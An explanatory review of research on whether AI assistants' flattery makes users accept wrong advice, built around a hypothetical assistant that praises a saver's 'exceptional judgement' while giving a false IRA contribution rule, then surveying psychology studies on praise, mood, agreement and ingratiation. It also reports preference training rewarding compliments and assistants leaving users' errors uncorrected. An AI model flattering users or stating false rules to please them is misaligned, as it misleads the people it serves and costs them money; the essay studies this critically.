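# Does Flattery from AI Assistants Make Users More Likely to Accept Wrong Advice?

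## What counts as flattery and as accepting wrong advice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, edit drafts and give advice on money, health and work. Their replies often praise the user, and some of the replies are wrong. Whether the praise makes people more likely to accept the errors depends on human judgement as much as on software. Psychologists, computer scientists and AI companies have studied the question in different ways, often using the same words to mean different things.

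Suppose that in December 2026 a 40-year-old American tells an assistant that she plans to put $7,500 into a traditional IRA, a tax-favoured retirement account, and asks whether she can save any more that way this year. The assistant replies that she has exceptional judgement about money, and that she can put another $7,500 into a Roth IRA, a second type of retirement account, because the annual limit applies to each account separately. The assistant is wrong about the limit. According to *Retirement topics IRA contribution limits*, from the US tax agency, the IRS, the 2026 limit of $7,500 for people under 50 covers all of a person's traditional and Roth IRAs together. The IRS charges 6% a year on any excess, so if she follows the advice, she owes $450 for every year that the extra money stays in the account.

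The assistant could state the same false rule but change the words around it. It could write "Yes, I would put the $7,500 into the traditional IRA too", which agrees with her decision without praising her. It could write "Retirement planning can feel lonely, and I'm happy to go through it with you", which is warm but doesn't evaluate her or take her side. Or it could write "You have exceptional judgement about money, but I would use the Roth and skip the traditional IRA", which praises her but disagrees with her plan. All of these replies lead to the same tax bill if she fills both accounts. An experiment that compared the original reply with a bare statement of the rule would measure an effect of praise. If the experiment used the agreeing or the warm reply instead, it would measure an effect of agreement or warmth, even though the chatbots might seem alike to the people using them.

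### Praise, flattery, agreement and warmth

*Praise* is a positive evaluation of the user or of something the user said, did or made. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes praise from validating an emotion, as in "I understand why you feel that way." "That is a brilliant insight" is praise because it evaluates the user's thinking. *Flattery* is praise beyond what the user's contribution warrants, so nobody can identify it from the wording alone. Congratulating a child on adding 5 and 5 may be appropriate, but congratulating a mathematics professor on it would be absurd. The paper therefore scores excessive praise by subtracting the praise the situation warrants from the praise in the reply. People will differ over what is warranted. When two teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged the same replies with only a definition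 of praise to guide them, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The saver's case is fairly clear, though, because paying the maximum into an IRA is sensible but quite ordinary, and "exceptional" overstates it.

Praise can also differ in its target, which may be the person ("You have exceptional judgement"), the process ("You compared your options carefully") or the outcome ("This is a strong plan"). Psychologists introduced the distinction because the effects differ. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues' summary of that research, praise for the person is associated with self-worth that depends on success, and praise for the process with greater persistence. The target also affects whether praise can seem to confirm wrong advice. A plan that breaks the contribution limit is not a strong one, so a user could reasonably take "This is a strong plan" as confirmation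 that the plan is legal. Praise for the outcome therefore overlaps with agreement, whereas "You have exceptional judgement" gives the user no information about tax law.

*Agreement* means taking the user's side on a claim or decision, with or without praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used simple sums to separate agreement from praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can repeat the 5, call the user brilliant, or do both. The researchers kept only sums and facts that the model got right when no user had offered an opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference. They then found separate patterns of internal activity for agreeing with a false claim and for praising. Strengthening the praise pattern made the model praise more but barely changed how often it agreed, and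 the reverse was also true. This is good evidence that a developer could reduce one behaviour without changing the other, but it doesn't show how either behaviour affects a reader.

*Warmth* is a friendly, caring manner, which need not include praise or agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model as warm if its output leads users to infer good intentions. They trained models to be warm on replies with more empathy, informal language, inclusive pronouns such as "we", and validating language. Validating language is close to agreement, and few studies vary warmth alone.

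*Sycophancy* is the umbrella term for excessive agreement, validation or flattery by an AI model. The word has a narrower meaning in ordinary English. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people for personal gain. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that the definition should leave out self-interest when applied to machines, because a language model has no career to advance and its flattery comes from its training and design. The paper also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, the generation of claims with no basis in reality. A sycophantic reply may be accurate, and the saver's false tax rule could appear in a reply without flattery.

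Researchers use "sycophancy" to cover several behaviours, so a finding that an assistant is sycophantic may not be evidence that it flatters. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on the subject. Of these, 44 dealt with models that openly give way to a user's factual or logical error, and 12 dealt with explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work. (A paper could count under both.) Two of the standard tests also rank Google's Gemini differently. It is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which challenges correct answers, and the least on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate particular behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21, though individual experts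 differed widely.

### Two routes to error

The saver's mistake began with the assistant, since she had expressed no view on whether each account has its own limit. She could instead have written that each IRA has its own limit, so she would put $7,500 into both, and the assistant could have called this a smart plan. The false rule and the result would be the same, but the mistake would have begun with her and the assistant would have endorsed it.

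The consumer organisation Which? has found British examples of assistants making their own errors and of assistants leaving a user's error uncorrected. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT said that the national deposit guarantee protects savings up to £85,000, several months after the limit had risen to £120,000. In another test, Which? deliberately asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the allowance for these tax-free accounts was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out the mistake. An assistant can accept a user's mistake without explicitly agreeing with it, by answering as if it were true.

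The question of whether flattery makes people accept wrong advice is mainly about errors that the assistant introduces. Much of the research concerns the user's own errors, because studies of sycophancy often begin with a false claim from the user and test whether the model agrees. This evidence does not transfer easily, because a user who already believes the false claim has nothing to adopt. The assistant can only change her confidence or her chance of discovering the error. It is also hard to praise a mistaken plan without endorsing the mistake, so praise and agreement are difficult to separate.

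Users may also abandon correct answers and keep wrong ones at different rates. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI models. When a team's first answer was correct, wrong advice led the team to abandon it only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when the models agreed on the same wrong answer. When a team's first answer was wrong and one model confirmed it, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, since teams that started out wrong had probably met harder questions. The comparison also concerns agreement rather than praise. Still, it is a reason to count the two kinds of error separately.

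### Accepting advice and telling right from wrong

*Wrong advice* is an answer or recommendation that is incorrect by a standard researchers set before the user sees it. For the saver, the standard is the IRS's rule. *Acceptance* means that the user adopts the advice as her answer, belief or action. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares several ways to measure it. The simplest is to check whether the final answer matches the AI's, but this also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. A better method is to record people's answers before they see the advice and count how many switch. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the AI's estimate as a share of the distance between that estimate and their first one. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on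 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

*Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it the same way and contrasts it with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the term only to users who had the correct answer first and then abandoned it. The saver would not count under that definition, because she had no first answer in one version of her story and a wrong first answer in the other.

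*Verification* is checking the advice against another source before deciding, which would take her a few minutes on the tax agency's website. *Ground-truth feedback* is learning the correct answer after deciding. She may get no feedback until a tax notice arrives, and plenty of advice never leads to any.

*Discrimination* is how well a user tells right advice from wrong, which is different from how readily they accept advice in general. The hypothetical rates below show why the difference matters. They assume that the assistant is right 80% of the time and that each question has two possible answers, so a user who rejects wrong advice always gets the right answer.

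| Assistant's manner | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 40% | 68 |
| Flattering, and users accept more of everything | 80% | 50% | 74 |
| Flattering, and users accept only more errors | 70% | 50% | 66 |

In both flattering cases, acceptance of wrong advice rises by ten percentage points. When users accept more of everything, they also take more of the good advice, and because the assistant is usually right, they make more correct decisions than before. Their discrimination, measured crudely as the gap between the two acceptance rates, stays at 30 points. The gain in correct decisions depends on the assistant's accuracy. If the assistant is right half the time, neutral and more trusting users both make 65 correct decisions, and if it is right less often, the more trusting users make fewer than the neutral ones.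 When users accept more wrong advice but no more right advice, the gap shrinks to 20 points and they make fewer correct decisions with any assistant that ever errs. An experiment has to include right advice as well as wrong advice to distinguish the two cases, and signal detection measures do this more exactly than a simple gap.

One experiment found a pattern like that of the trusting users in the table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The added detail raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. People followed the system more but were no better at spotting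 its errors. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, too little for the study to distinguish from chance. The experiment involved no praise, but a study of flattery could easily produce the same pattern, and reporting only the increase in accepted wrong advice would mislead readers.

### Preference training and randomised experiments

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on what people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores replies. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores, so a one-point lead means people prefer that reply about 73% of the time. The company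 then adjusts the assistant towards replies that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The preferences can come from *user approval*, meaning ratings, thumbs-up clicks or choices between responses. The scores reflect what people liked, which is not always what was true. If raters cannot see that a tax rule is false but enjoy reading that they have exceptional judgement, the reward model can learn to favour the compliment and miss the error. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that this kind of training is the primary cause of sycophancy, though this is informed opinion rather than a measurement of the cause.

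If a company's records showed that the users who receive the most praise also act on the most wrong advice, praise might be the cause. The same pattern could also appear without any effect of praise, if beginners show assistants more first attempts, receive more encouragement and know less about the subject. Rehani and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous correlation. People who read a conversation and rated the chatbot as more excited also tended to see it more favourably, but the excitement may have won them over, or readers who already liked the chatbot may have seen more excitement in it. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the flattering version. Each group then has a similar mix of beginners and experts, so a difference in acceptance too large to be luck must come from the difference between the versions. If the flattering version also agrees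 more or writes at greater length, however, the experiment cannot show which of these features caused the effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave every version of its chatbot identical instructions on tone, formatting and style, and varied only how it responded to people's views. Its comparison therefore tests affirmation of a person's views and reasoning, and some of that affirmation may have come as praise.

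## Theories of how praise changes scrutiny and advice-taking

A compliment on the saver's judgement could make her more likely to accept the false tax rule only indirectly, by changing her feelings about the assistant, her mood, her confidence or the effort she puts into checking. Psychologists have proposed a mechanism for each of these, mostly to explain how people respond to advertisements, speeches and human advisers. Some mechanisms imply that praise makes people accept more wrong advice, and others imply that it makes them accept less. Few of the supporting experiments used praise, so applying most of them to flattery means assuming that a compliment produces the same liking, gratitude or confidence that the researchers produced by other means.

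### Liking as a shortcut

Two theories from the 1980s distinguish between thinking through a message and relying on a simple cue, such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking about the merits of the arguments, and people do more of it when they are both motivated and able to. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people can rely on rules of thumb ("heuristics"), such as "people we like are usually right." They can also examine the arguments at the same time, and they stop examining them once they feel sure enough for the decision at hand.

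On either theory, the saver reads the compliment and likes the assistant for it. She doesn't know the tax rules and would rather not look them up, so she relies on that liking instead of checking the advice. An experiment that Chaiken published in 1980 supports the idea that liking can replace checking. Students read a message from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker, who gave either two arguments or six. Only the number of arguments affected the opinions of students who expected to discuss the topic later, and only their liking for the speaker affected the opinions of students who expected to discuss something else.

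The saver has a reason to think carefully because $7,500 is at stake. But she may be unable to judge a claim about tax law however hard she thinks, and would then have to rely mostly on a shortcut. Liking the assistant doesn't help her distinguish its true statements from its false ones, so this mechanism should increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

Researchers often measure how carefully people read a message by giving some of them strong arguments and others weak ones. If the two groups end up with very different opinions, they were probably paying attention. The method is useful, but a strong argument can still be wrong. For example, an assistant can fluently and convincingly explain a tax rule that doesn't exist.

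### Good mood and gratitude

A compliment may put the user in a good mood. Diane Mackie and Leila Worth argued in 1989 that happy people have less attention to spare, because a good mood brings other pleasant things to mind. In their experiments, happy students with limited time to read a message responded much the same to strong arguments as to weak ones. When happy students could take as long as they liked, they read for longer, and strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. A user cheered by a compliment would then be worse at telling good advice from bad when in a hurry, but might not be with more time.

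Duane Wegener, Petty and Stephen Smith replied in 1995 that happy people choose what to think about. They want to stay happy, so they avoid dwelling on a depressing message but will read a pleasant one closely. In one of their experiments, happy students scrutinised an uplifting message more than sad students did, and a depressing message less. The false tax rule is good news for the saver because it would let her shelter another $7,500 from tax, so on this account a good mood could make her examine it more carefully. The correct rule is disappointing, and she might prefer not to think about it. The effect of praise would therefore depend on the time available and on whether the advice is welcome, and a good mood would not always make people more gullible.

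Gratitude is more specific than a good mood because it is usually a response to something another person did. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) tested whether gratitude makes people take more advice. In the first experiment, 109 students estimated the weights of people in three photographs and then watched a film clip of a man receiving an unexpected favour from his co-workers, of unfair treatment, or of fish on a coral reef. The students then saw someone else's estimates and could revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.55 after the favour, 0.27 after the fish and 0.17 after the unfair treatment. A second experiment produced similar figures, and the grateful students in it also rated their adviser as more trustworthy, although the adviser had nothing to do with the film.

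The advice in the first experiment was always within 10 pounds of the true weight, so the grateful students made the most accurate final estimates, with an average error of 13.6 pounds, compared with 17.3 for the students who had watched the fish. Bad advice would reverse this benefit. If someone correctly guesses 150 pounds and the adviser says 200, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 produces a final error of 13.5 pounds, and a weight of 0.55 produces an error of 27.5. The real weights would probably be lower, because Ilan Yaniv found in 2004 that people discount advice more heavily the further it is from their own opinion.

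This evidence would need independent replication before anyone relied on it. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers, Maurice Schweitzer reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments. He says he never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers, though she denies misconduct. The reported effect is also very large for a film clip, which doubled the weight people put on advice.

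Dunn and Schweitzer's earlier *Feeling and believing* (2005) gives the idea some support without relying on Gino's data. In its five experiments, gratitude and happiness increased trust in settings unrelated to the emotion. Pride affected trust significantly less than gratitude did. This could matter a good deal for flattery, because someone told she has exceptional judgement may feel more proud than grateful. *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, a management blog's summary of other experiments, reports that people were more willing to take advice when they felt shame than when they felt pride. This second-hand evidence also suggests that praise could make people less receptive to an adviser.

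Even the link between gratitude and returning a favour is less certain than it once seemed. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* (Peng, Malafosse and colleagues) reports a failed attempt to repeat a well-known 2006 experiment in which people who had received help were more helpful in return.

### Agreement as a sign of competence

People can come to trust an adviser without feeling anything in particular about it. If the saver cannot check whether the assistant's earlier answers were right, she can still judge it by how often they matched her own. This method is sensible when she and the assistant make their mistakes independently. If a question has two possible answers, and she is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, they will agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If she is right 70% of the time, she will agree more often with the better of two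 advisers, on 62% of questions with one who is 80% accurate and on 54% with one who is 60% accurate.

Judging an adviser by how often they agree with you is unreliable when their answers depend on yours. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) tested both dependent and independent advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, judged which had more, and heard a virtual adviser's opinion before giving a final answer. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. When the advisers' errors were independent, both groups put more trust in the accurate advisers, and the study found no reliable difference between the groups.

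The second experiment, with 46 participants, varied accuracy and agreement independently. Advisers were right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to the advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy made no detectable difference to the ratings. With feedback, accuracy mattered more than agreement, though participants still preferred the agreeable advisers. The adviser designed to be inaccurate but agreeable agreed on 83% of the trials that the participant had got wrong and 79% of those the participant had got right, so its agreement was slight evidence that the participant had made a mistake.

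Among participants without feedback, the adviser's accuracy still had some effect on how far they changed their confidence after hearing the advice, but agreement had a larger one. Pescetelli and Yeung think that people give more credit for agreement on answers they already feel sure of. In a third experiment, they matched three advisers for accuracy and overall agreement, but one agreed most often when the participant was confident. Participants without feedback trusted that adviser more than one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence, while those with feedback rated it lowest of the three.

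An assistant that endorses the saver's opinions for a few weeks could earn her trust in this way, and she could then accept its false rule about IRAs. The experiment is good evidence that agreement has this effect, but the advisers never praised anyone. Praise for her plan would also count as agreement, but "You have exceptional judgement" would count only if she already believed it and gave the assistant credit for noticing. It is plausible that she would, but the dot experiments didn't test this.

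### Confidence, self-affirmation and suspicion

Praise could also protect people from bad advice by making them surer of their own answers. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that raised people's confidence by making them feel powerful. The 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars, then wrote about a time when they had power over others or over a situation, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten recently. Those who recalled having power were more confident in their estimates but no more accurate. They gave another person's estimates a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who recalled lacking power and 0.26 for those who described their meals.

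That advice was correct, so ignoring it could only make estimates less accurate. In another experiment, participants estimated university tuition fees using real advice of mixed quality, and the powerful group again gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Their final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. If flattery has the same effect, users will reject more of an assistant's wrong advice and more of its good advice.

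This depends on the user having an answer of her own. A saver who has never thought about whether each account has a separate limit has no estimate to weigh against the assistant's, and extra confidence in her judgement might as easily make her more confident in her decision to trust it. If she already believes that the limits are separate, that confidence could lead her to dismiss a correct warning. The evidence also concerns power, which includes control over other people, and a compliment doesn't give her that control.

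Self-affirmation theory addresses why people resist evidence against beliefs they care about. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed that such evidence threatens a person's sense of being good and capable, and that a reminder of another source of self-worth makes the threat easier to bear, so the person becomes less defensive. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this with invented praise in the second study of *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*. Eighty students with firm views on the death penalty took a test of "social perceptiveness". The experimenter told half of them that they had done extraordinarily well, answering 22 of 25 questions correctly and placing in the top 5%. The other half received no score. All of them then read a scientific report that contradicted their view. Of the praised students, 61.9% moved at least two points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared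 with 39.5% of the others.

The researchers had invented both the test scores and the report, so the praised students became more willing to accept an unwelcome claim based on fictitious research. Praise from an assistant might likewise make users more willing to accept a false claim. However, the students were praised for a skill unrelated to the death penalty. If an assistant compliments the saver's financial judgement while correcting a financial mistake, the praise might instead give her a reason to stand by the mistake.

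The theory also suggests that affirmation can make people more critical of welcome advice. In the third study by Cohen and colleagues, people with strong opinions on abortion wrote about a personal quality or value after reading a debate. Those who wrote about one that mattered to them rated the debater on their own side less favourably than the rest did (5.76 against 6.17 out of 9). Affirmation might similarly make the saver a little more critical of a rule that suits her. But the theory is about beliefs that form part of a person's identity, and few people hold such beliefs about IRA limits. *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (2009) also mentions research in which affirmation reduced open-mindedness in negotiation.

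The confidence and affirmation explanations both assume that the person takes the praise more or less at face value, but she may instead wonder why the assistant is being so nice. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people learn over their lives how salespeople and advertisers operate and interpret a tactic differently once they recognise it. A compliment that seemed friendly then looks like an attempt to sell something, and the person can discount what follows or examine it more closely.

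Gino and Schweitzer make a similar point about gratitude, warning that a gift may backfire if it looks like a crude attempt to win favour. Cohen and colleagues disguised their death-penalty studies as research on memory and social perceptiveness because earlier work had found that people resist persuasion more when they know it is coming. Suspicion should therefore make users check advice more and accept less of it, whether right or wrong, but only if they notice the motive. The saver might distrust a compliment from a broker on commission but not the same compliment from a chatbot, which has no obvious stake in which retirement account they choose.

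### Praise before and after the advice

Several of these mechanisms work through confidence, and its effect depends on when it rises. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who feel confident before reading a message see less need to think about it. If they become confident afterwards, this can't change how carefully they read, but it can make them trust the thoughts they had while reading.

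Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Self-Affirmation in Nonthreatening Persuasion Domains*, tested this with an advertisement for an imaginary mobile phone. The strong version described a waterproof, shock-resistant phone with low battery consumption, while the weak version described one with a clock and a two-digit password. Students in Madrid raised their confidence by writing about their most important values, while a control group wrote about values that mattered little to them. They wrote before seeing the advertisement in the first experiment and after seeing it in the second. The figures are average ratings of the phone, and higher is better.

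| When students wrote about their values | Group | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advertisement | Control | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Before the advertisement | Affirmed | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| After the advertisement | Control | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| After the advertisement | Affirmed | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Affirming students before the advertisement narrowed the gap between strong and weak arguments, which suggests that they were reading less carefully, while affirming them afterwards widened it. The change in the gap was statistically reliable in both experiments, but two of the individual differences were not, including the rise from 4.3 to 4.8 for weak arguments. That rise is the experiment's closest result to greater acceptance of bad advice. There was clearer evidence that affirmed students were less impressed by good arguments.

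A third experiment assigned the order at random and used only the strong advertisement. Writing about honest behaviour before the advertisement lowered the phone's rating from 5.6 to 4.7. Writing about it afterwards raised the rating from 5.1 to 5.7, although that increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students' reported mood didn't change, so confidence is a better explanation than cheerfulness.

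The abortion study doesn't fit this account easily. Those participants also affirmed themselves after reading, yet they came away less sure of their views than the control group. The topics may explain the difference, since abortion bears on people's identity in a way that phones don't. For ordinary questions about money, software or travel, the phone experiments are probably the better guide. The results on power do fit the account, because when See and colleagues raised people's confidence after they had made their own estimates but before they saw the advice, those people held on to their estimates.

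A compliment at the start of the reply, then, could make the saver read the tax rule less carefully. The same compliment at the end would make her more confident in her reaction to the rule, whether she believed it or doubted it. In a conversation the two positions overlap, because praise at the end of one answer comes just before the next.

### Predictions by mechanism

The table assumes that praise triggers each mechanism and that wrong advice comes with weaker arguments than right advice. The second assumption matters for mood and for confidence raised beforehand. If an assistant defends a false rule as convincingly as a true one, careless readers will probably treat the two alike. The verification column is the least certain because these experiments measured opinions, estimates and trust, not whether people checked the advice against another source.

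| Mechanism | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking as a shortcut | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Good mood, with little time or an unpleasant message | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Good mood, with a pleasant message | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Gratitude | Rises | Rises | Probably falls |
| Past agreement as a sign of competence | Rises | Rises | Falls |
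| Confidence in an answer the user already has | Falls if it contradicts that answer | Falls if it contradicts that answer | Falls |
| Self-affirmation, where a valued belief is at stake | Rises if unwelcome, falls if welcome | Rises if unwelcome, may fall if welcome | Unclear |
| Suspicion of a persuasion motive | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Confidence raised before the advice | Rises | Falls | Falls |
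| Confidence raised after the advice | Rises if the user believed it, falls if she doubted it | Rises if the user believed it, falls if she doubted it | Probably falls |

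## Experiments on flattery between people

Psychologists have tested compliments directly in research on how subordinates, salespeople and politicians win people over. The American psychologist Edward Jones began that research. His 1964 book *Ingratiation* described how people make themselves attractive to someone who can do something for them, while hiding their purpose.

Jones listed several tactics: complimenting the person, agreeing with their opinions, doing them favours and presenting yourself in a good light. He thought compliments work because people find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and that they work best when they praise qualities a person hopes to have but isn't sure about. A saver who wants to be good with money but doesn't know the tax rules fits that description. Jones also thought flatterers seldom need to lie. They can praise the good part of a plan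 and keep quiet about the rest.

### Liking and perceived competence

In 1986 Jones, Debra Godfrey and Charles Lord tested ingratiation in fifty pairs of Princeton students who didn't know each other. Each pair held two 20-minute conversations a week apart. Before the second, the researchers told one student in each pair either to make the other like them or to come across as extremely competent. Students who tried to be liked saw their average likeability rating rise from 6.55 to 7.35, while their competence rating barely changed (5.85 before, 5.80 after). Those who tried to seem competent barely raised their competence rating and became less likeable. The students chose their own methods, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of praise. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that liking an adviser always makes people think the adviser knows more.

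A decade later, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), Gordon combined the results of 69 studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. Compliments and agreement tended to increase liking, while self-promotion did not.

Flattery also works less well when the flatterer's motive is obvious. Once Gordon allowed for this, where a study took place no longer made a reliable difference to the results. That may help explain why Chad Higgins, Timothy Judge and Gerald Ferris reported in 2003 a correlation of 0.33 between ingratiation and ratings in laboratory studies but only 0.21 in field studies. Squaring these figures shows that ingratiation was associated with about 11% of the variation in ratings in the laboratory and 4% in the field.

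### Why the person flattered is less suspicious

Onlookers often notice flattery that its target misses, and they judge the flatterer less favourably than the target does. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), the psychologist Roos Vonk argued that vanity explains this difference, because targets want the compliment to be true and so have a reason to think the flatterer sincere, while onlookers gain nothing by believing it.

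Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed a different explanation, that the target is busy. Noticing a salesperson's motive takes attention, and a customer who is also choosing a jacket and keeping up a conversation has little to spare. In their experiments, busy targets and unoccupied observers both took the motive into account when it came readily to mind. When it was less obvious, busy targets were less likely than observers to think of it and rated the salesperson as more sincere.

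The two explanations have different implications for whether a pause before deciding would protect people from flattery. A pause should bring back some of the target's suspicion if she is only distracted, but if she wants to believe the compliment, she may use the time to think of reasons why it is true. Both explanations could apply to the saver, since she is thinking about account limits while she reads that her judgement is exceptional. The motive behind a chatbot's compliment is probably also hard to spot.

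In an experiment reported in *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), people received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback from faces on a screen. They recognised the flattery and judged it less reliable than the sincere praise, but still preferred the flattering face to the neutral one. People with a stronger taste for praise showed a smaller difference in how much they liked the sincere face and the flattering one.

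People with low self-esteem tend to reject compliments because they don't think they deserve them, according to *New perspectives on the praise literature* (Morton, Mikolajczak and Luminet, 2020). This limits Jones's idea that compliments work best when they address self-doubt. A person may welcome reassurance about a skill she is unsure of, but not if the compliment is too far from what she believes about herself.

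Onlookers are not neutral judges of flattery either. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who see someone else receive a compliment immediately compare themselves with that person, even if they think well of the flatterer on reflection. An observer's apparent good judgement may therefore be partly envy. An observer can still raise a doubt, but Du and colleagues point out that bystanders rarely see what a chatbot tells its user.

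### Compliments that people have already discounted

Recognising flattery may not cancel its effect. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). They distinguished implicit attitudes, which are people's immediate reactions, from explicit attitudes, which people form after thinking. In one study, which HKUST summarises, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers recorded the students' immediate and considered reactions to the store. Three days later, they asked the students about the store again and whether they intended to buy anything there.

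When the students had time to think, they discounted the compliments because the store obviously wanted their custom. Their immediate, or implicit, attitude stayed more favourable, and the two attitudes coexisted. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* adds that the implicit attitude had more influence on what followed. Jackson's *In an Age of Authenticity, Does Insincere Flattery Fit?*, a guide for estate agents based on the research, says this attitude was also harder to change with negative information.

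These results complicate the prediction that suspicion makes people accept less. A user who dismisses a phrase like "exceptional judgement" as flattery might still think a little better of the assistant, and might act on that feeling when she is in a hurry. But the sample was only 55 students, and their first reactions were only correlated with their later intentions. Students who enjoy shopping could have reacted more warmly to the store and been keener to buy from it whatever the leaflet said. The leaflet also made no claim that could turn out to be false, so the experiment did not test whether flattery makes people believe wrong advice, such as a false rule about tax.

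Chan and Sengupta also changed how people felt about themselves before the flattery. Medical Economics reports that the effect was stronger after people criticised themselves and weaker after they affirmed themselves. This supports Vonk's argument that people accept flattery because they want to feel good about themselves. It also suggests that someone who has just made an embarrassing mistake is easier to flatter than someone who is content.

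More recent research on hairdressers and other service workers found a similar pattern. *The surprising power of giving a compliment back* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that when a worker returns a customer's compliment, the worker's compliment seems less sincere but still builds rapport. Customers who received one felt better about the service and were more willing to recommend the worker.

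### Getting people to do things

*Exploring the Efficacy of Compliments as a Tactic for Securing Compliance*, by Naomi Grant, Leandre Fabrigar and Heidi Lim (2010), shifted the focus from liking to compliance, meaning agreement to a request. Later researchers cite it as evidence that a compliment can produce compliance either directly or by making people like the person asking.

John Seiter found a similar effect on tips in a study published in 2007. Two waitresses in northern Utah served 94 pairs of diners and complimented some pairs on their choice of dish. Those pairs tipped 18.94% on average, compared with 16.41% for the rest. The waitresses knew which pairs they had complimented, so they may have been friendlier to them in other ways.

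Taking advice requires a person to believe something, unlike tipping or doing a favour. A diner who leaves an extra dollar knows what it costs and may simply be returning a kindness. The saver would not knowingly pay a penalty to be polite, so she would follow the advice only if she accepted the factual claim behind it.

A compliment can also reduce compliance. *Need help?*, a post by an experimenter on the Leiden Psychology Blog, describes preliminary findings from a study in which participants solved a Sudoku puzzle and were then complimented on their performance, complimented on their appearance or not complimented at all. The experimenter then pretended to drop some pens by accident and counted how many each participant picked up. Participants praised for their performance picked up fewer pens than those who received no compliment, and those praised for their appearance came in between.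 Yet participants liked the experimenter more after a compliment. The post gives no sample size, so the drop in helping may not be reliable. If it is reliable, measuring only how much participants liked the experimenter would have led to the wrong prediction about how much they helped.

Cavazza and Guidetti (2018), in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, found no sign that flattering a crowd backfires, even though each listener can see that the speaker would say the same to anyone. In their first experiment, 63 Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. In some versions he added that he was sure to gather good ideas in a particular department because he had always valued its students. Students rated him more highly when he flattered their own department than when he flattered nobody. When he flattered the philosophy department, to which none of them belonged,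 their ratings fell in between and did not differ reliably from those in either of the other conditions.

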